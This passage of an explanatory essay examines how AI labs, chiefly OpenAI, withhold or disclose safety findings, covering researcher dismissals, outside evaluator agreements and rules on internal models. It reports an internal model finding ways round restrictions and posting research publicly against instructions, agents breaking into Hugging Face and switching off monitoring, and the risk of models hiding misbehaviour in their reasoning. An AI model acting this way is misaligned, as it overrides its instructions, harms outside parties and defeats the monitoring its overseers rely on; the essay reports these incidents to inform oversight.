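| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| All generative AI research | 3,578 | 1,527 |

(The counts give each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.)

Companies published almost as much as universities on factual and coding errors, although they wrote fewer than half as many papers overall. Customers complain about these errors, and a company that reduces them has a better product to sell. Showing how easily a chatbot manipulates people doesn't help its maker sell it. None of the papers on behaviour from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

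These counts don't show that companies suppressed anything. A company may never have done the research, or may have kept it for its own engineers. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents labs publish with new models, which contain many safety results. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other words. And the companies' 4% isn't much lower than the universities' 6%, so universities neglect these subjects too.

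Universities can't see how people use the models, because the companies hold the records of conversations, complaints and failures. Strauss and colleagues point out that these records could reveal bias or manipulation that companies don't want to publicise, so the organisations best able to study such harms have the least reason to do so publicly. They propose giving approved researchers limited samples of the records, accredited auditors more, and regulators the power to demand the rest.

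### Disputes over unwelcome findings

Outsiders rarely learn that a lab has withheld a particular finding. The known cases come mainly from people who were unhappy about the decision, so those cases are probably a biased sample.

DeepMind reportedly held back research on weaknesses in both ChatGPT and its own models, a claim that Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also repeats. If so, both decisions made the industry's models look better in the public record than they were. DeepMind responded that it follows responsible disclosure. If it told OpenAI privately, ChatGPT's users may have lost little, but researchers studying other chatbots still couldn't check whether those had the same weaknesses.

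The dispute over OpenAI's economic research is about the tone of that research as a whole. Economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025. According to eWeek, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish on AI's harm to the economy, and that this contributed to at least two departures, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Some insiders said the company preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

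OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the team's work since hiring its first chief economist. That may well be true, but a team that does more work can still publish selectively. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he didn't think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects. He added that it is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and should take responsibility for outcomes. This could mean that OpenAI should help solve the problems it describes, or that it should publish a problem only once it can help solve it. The second policy would delay bad news much more than good.

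Earlier departures fit the complaint but don't prove it. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, left in 2024 partly for "more freedom to publish", he wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, though he also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect" and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

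### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings were not about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three deny sharing confidential information and think the stated reasons were a pretext.

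*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the notes that a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. People can check these notes for signs of misbehaviour, and the paper urged developers to keep that possible. In August 2026 Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models that hide their notes. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he then showed Greenblatt a version of the proposal without company secrets.

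Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July and had brought in Greenblatt to help.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for a leak. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect, which Greenblatt denies. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the Signal app. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

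Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It didn't specify the breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private. That policy is normal, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the two accounts. Both could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a sound safety concern.

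Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to outside groups. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to do so. In their letter to OpenAI's leaders, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with such groups, so that "no one has to guess". OpenAI wrote in a company memo that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Clear rules would protect OpenAI's secrets as well as its staff, because researchers who don't know the rules may reveal too much, or say nothing out of caution.

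### When a lab should withhold a safety finding

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish because they may help people get past a model's safeguards or, as MIRI feared, speed up the whole field.

A less familiar worry is that published findings could teach future models to misbehave. A model trained on papers about how earlier models deceived their monitors might learn the same tricks, or learn that people expect AI to behave this way. This is plausible, but such papers are a tiny part of the training text, and a developer can filter them out of its own data. The worry gives a lab good reason to withhold exact test questions and long records of successful deception, but little reason to hide that the deception happened.

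But other labs may repeat a failure that nobody warned them about. Suppose a flaw in a common training method gives each of five labs a 10% chance of a serious accident. The chance that at least one has an accident is then 41%. If the first lab to notice the flaw publishes a warning that cuts each lab's risk to 2%, that chance falls to about 10%. The warning could briefly describe the flaw and how to look for it, while the lab keeps its own training method secret.

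In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. If training rewards a model for how its chain of thought looks, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning that hides misbehaviour from people who read it. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had happened but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It showed a draft of the disclosure to staff at Redwood Research and revised it in response to their most important criticisms. Publishing it let other labs check their own training for the same mistake without helping anyone build a weapon or a better chatbot.

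### A failure that OpenAI chose to disclose

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a more serious case involving the internal model that had disproved Erdős's geometry conjecture two months earlier. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. When a limited number of staff began using it, it behaved in ways the company's tests had not predicted. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round.

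OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can stop it. Checking each action separately had not been enough, because steps that each looked harmless could add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

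Other developers of long-running models could learn a lot from this without seeing the model. The improvement in memory is also an example of how a lab can handle a finding that helps both safety and sales. OpenAI revealed that this kind of training had helped but didn't publish the details.

In one of the failures, the model released research publicly. OpenAI was running an internal test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a better training method. It had been instructed to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but it posted them on the contest's public page because the contest's rules asked entrants to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but several participants had already seen the method, and a series of later record attempts cited it. A lab that wants to keep its methods secret now has to consider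 that its models, as well as its staff, could disclose them.

The report didn't give the number of incidents, how often they occurred per task, or the share that the new safeguards caught, all of which a reader would need to judge the risk. Outsiders could not test the model. OpenAI also disclosed the problem after it had a solution, which is easier for a company than announcing a failure it can't fix.

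The next day OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The first report had said that the long-running model had not seriously circumvented its safeguards since staff regained access several weeks earlier. The two disclosures don't necessarily conflict, because the attack happened while OpenAI was testing models in what it thought was an isolated environment. But someone who read only the first would have thought OpenAI had much better control of its internal models than it did. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI had told California's attorney general by November that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may date from after July.

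### Telling a few people instead of everyone

A lab that doesn't want to publish a finding can still tell people who can use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lets competitors warn each other about dangers in confidence, under an information-sharing agreement between members. These warnings could prevent much of the repetition described above, and a company may tell the Forum things it would never tell a journalist. But the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know what members have to share or what happens if they don't. Labs outside the Forum may never hear the warnings, and the public can't use them to compare companies, all of which may prefer to look safe.

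Outside evaluators can check a claim and tell the public whether it is true, but their independence depends on the terms they agree to. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account. METR also told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings from a later pilot project.

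In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the task, they may see partly trained models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

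Several safety researchers thought this fell short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

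The internal chat matters because evaluators can ask only about things they know exist. An employee might mention a failed test that appears in none of the documents OpenAI chose to provide. Employees are less likely to mention such a test if their employer has to be in the conversation.

Apollo's terms for publication are better. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These terms address selective publication, because readers will know when something is missing and roughly how much it matters. OpenAI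 and Apollo could still disagree about what is confidential, since nearly any bad result contains something a company could call confidential.

Anthropic offers METR broader access, including office space and internal tools, and tells employees to share information freely except in certain categories. One exception is model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak, according to Hindustan Times. That is a fair commercial concern, but the dismissed OpenAI researchers were most worried about new architectures. METR could still notice that a model's notes had become harder to read, but it might not be able to tell why.

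A lab can work with many outside testers and still not have its models under control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of external testers. The index came out in July, the same month as the Hugging Face attack.

Governments can examine dangers that a lab should not describe to anyone else, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the American centre found two new security flaws in an OpenAI product, so officials can find problems themselves as well as read what a company sends them. But a voluntary agreement lets the company decide what to submit, and the public heard about these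 flaws because OpenAI wrote about them.

If all of these arrangements miss something, an employee may still report it. Legal protection for whistleblowers is useful because employees can reveal findings that the company left out of every report. It works better for someone who reports a serious danger than for someone whose paper was blocked, and no law can easily protect an employee from being passed over for the next interesting project.

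### What the law requires for unreleased models

Most AI regulation starts to apply when a company offers a product to customers. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often run their internal models with fewer safeguards and give them more access to code and computers. Customers can't complain about a model they have never used, and academics can't test it. The table gives the main rules as the paper described them in January 2026, though later amendments may have changed some details.

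| Law | What a company must provide on internal models | What it can leave unseen |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of the company | The test data, and which internal models the registered company has |
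| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A general framework for safety and security; reports of serious incidents | The detailed model report, which is due only when a model goes on the market |

California's and New York's laws both explicitly mention internal use. The duties they impose depend partly on whether a company uses a model "extensively". Neither law defines that word, so companies have some freedom to decide which models count. Neither law provides for an independent check of the summaries. Of the two, only California's protects certain employees who report dangers. New York requires developers to register, so officials there know which companies should be reporting. The summaries are confidential in both states, so the public learns little from them.

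The European rules are less clear. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that internal use could fall under the Act unless this exemption applies. A model that only proves theorems might be exempt, but probably not if it also writes the company's software. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that does AI research for a company selling AI. Research and testing before internal use arguably fall outside the Act, which could matter a great deal, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

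Where the Act does apply, a developer must reassess a model after a "material" change in its abilities, but the developer decides what is material. An internal model can change every week, because no customer needs a stable version. Quarterly summaries can also miss changes, since a model could gain a dangerous ability and lose it between two summaries.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plant and can see the monitoring data as it arrives. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let US officials demand code, data and weights from AI companies. But it would penalise only companies that release a model, and officials would need to know which company to ask.

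California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on older law. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. He says nobody knows the true extent of the problem because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI lab had found the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims.

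If every major lab had the same problem, they might have benefited from warning each other earlier. But the lawsuit may make such warnings rarer. In his complaint, Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including a report in October that its internal agents had been able to switch off monitoring. He would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published nothing. Strauss and colleagues suggest protecting companies from some liability when they disclose problems, as American law does for banks that report suspicious payments. Such protection should cover only the act of reporting, or a company could escape responsibility for an attack by disclosing it.

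Mandatory summaries don't solve selective publication, because the company still writes them. The hypothetical lab could send officials an accurate summary of the 64 results it had published and leave out the other 36. If officials could demand a list of every test and rerun some, they would know which ones the lab had left out and could rerun those first.
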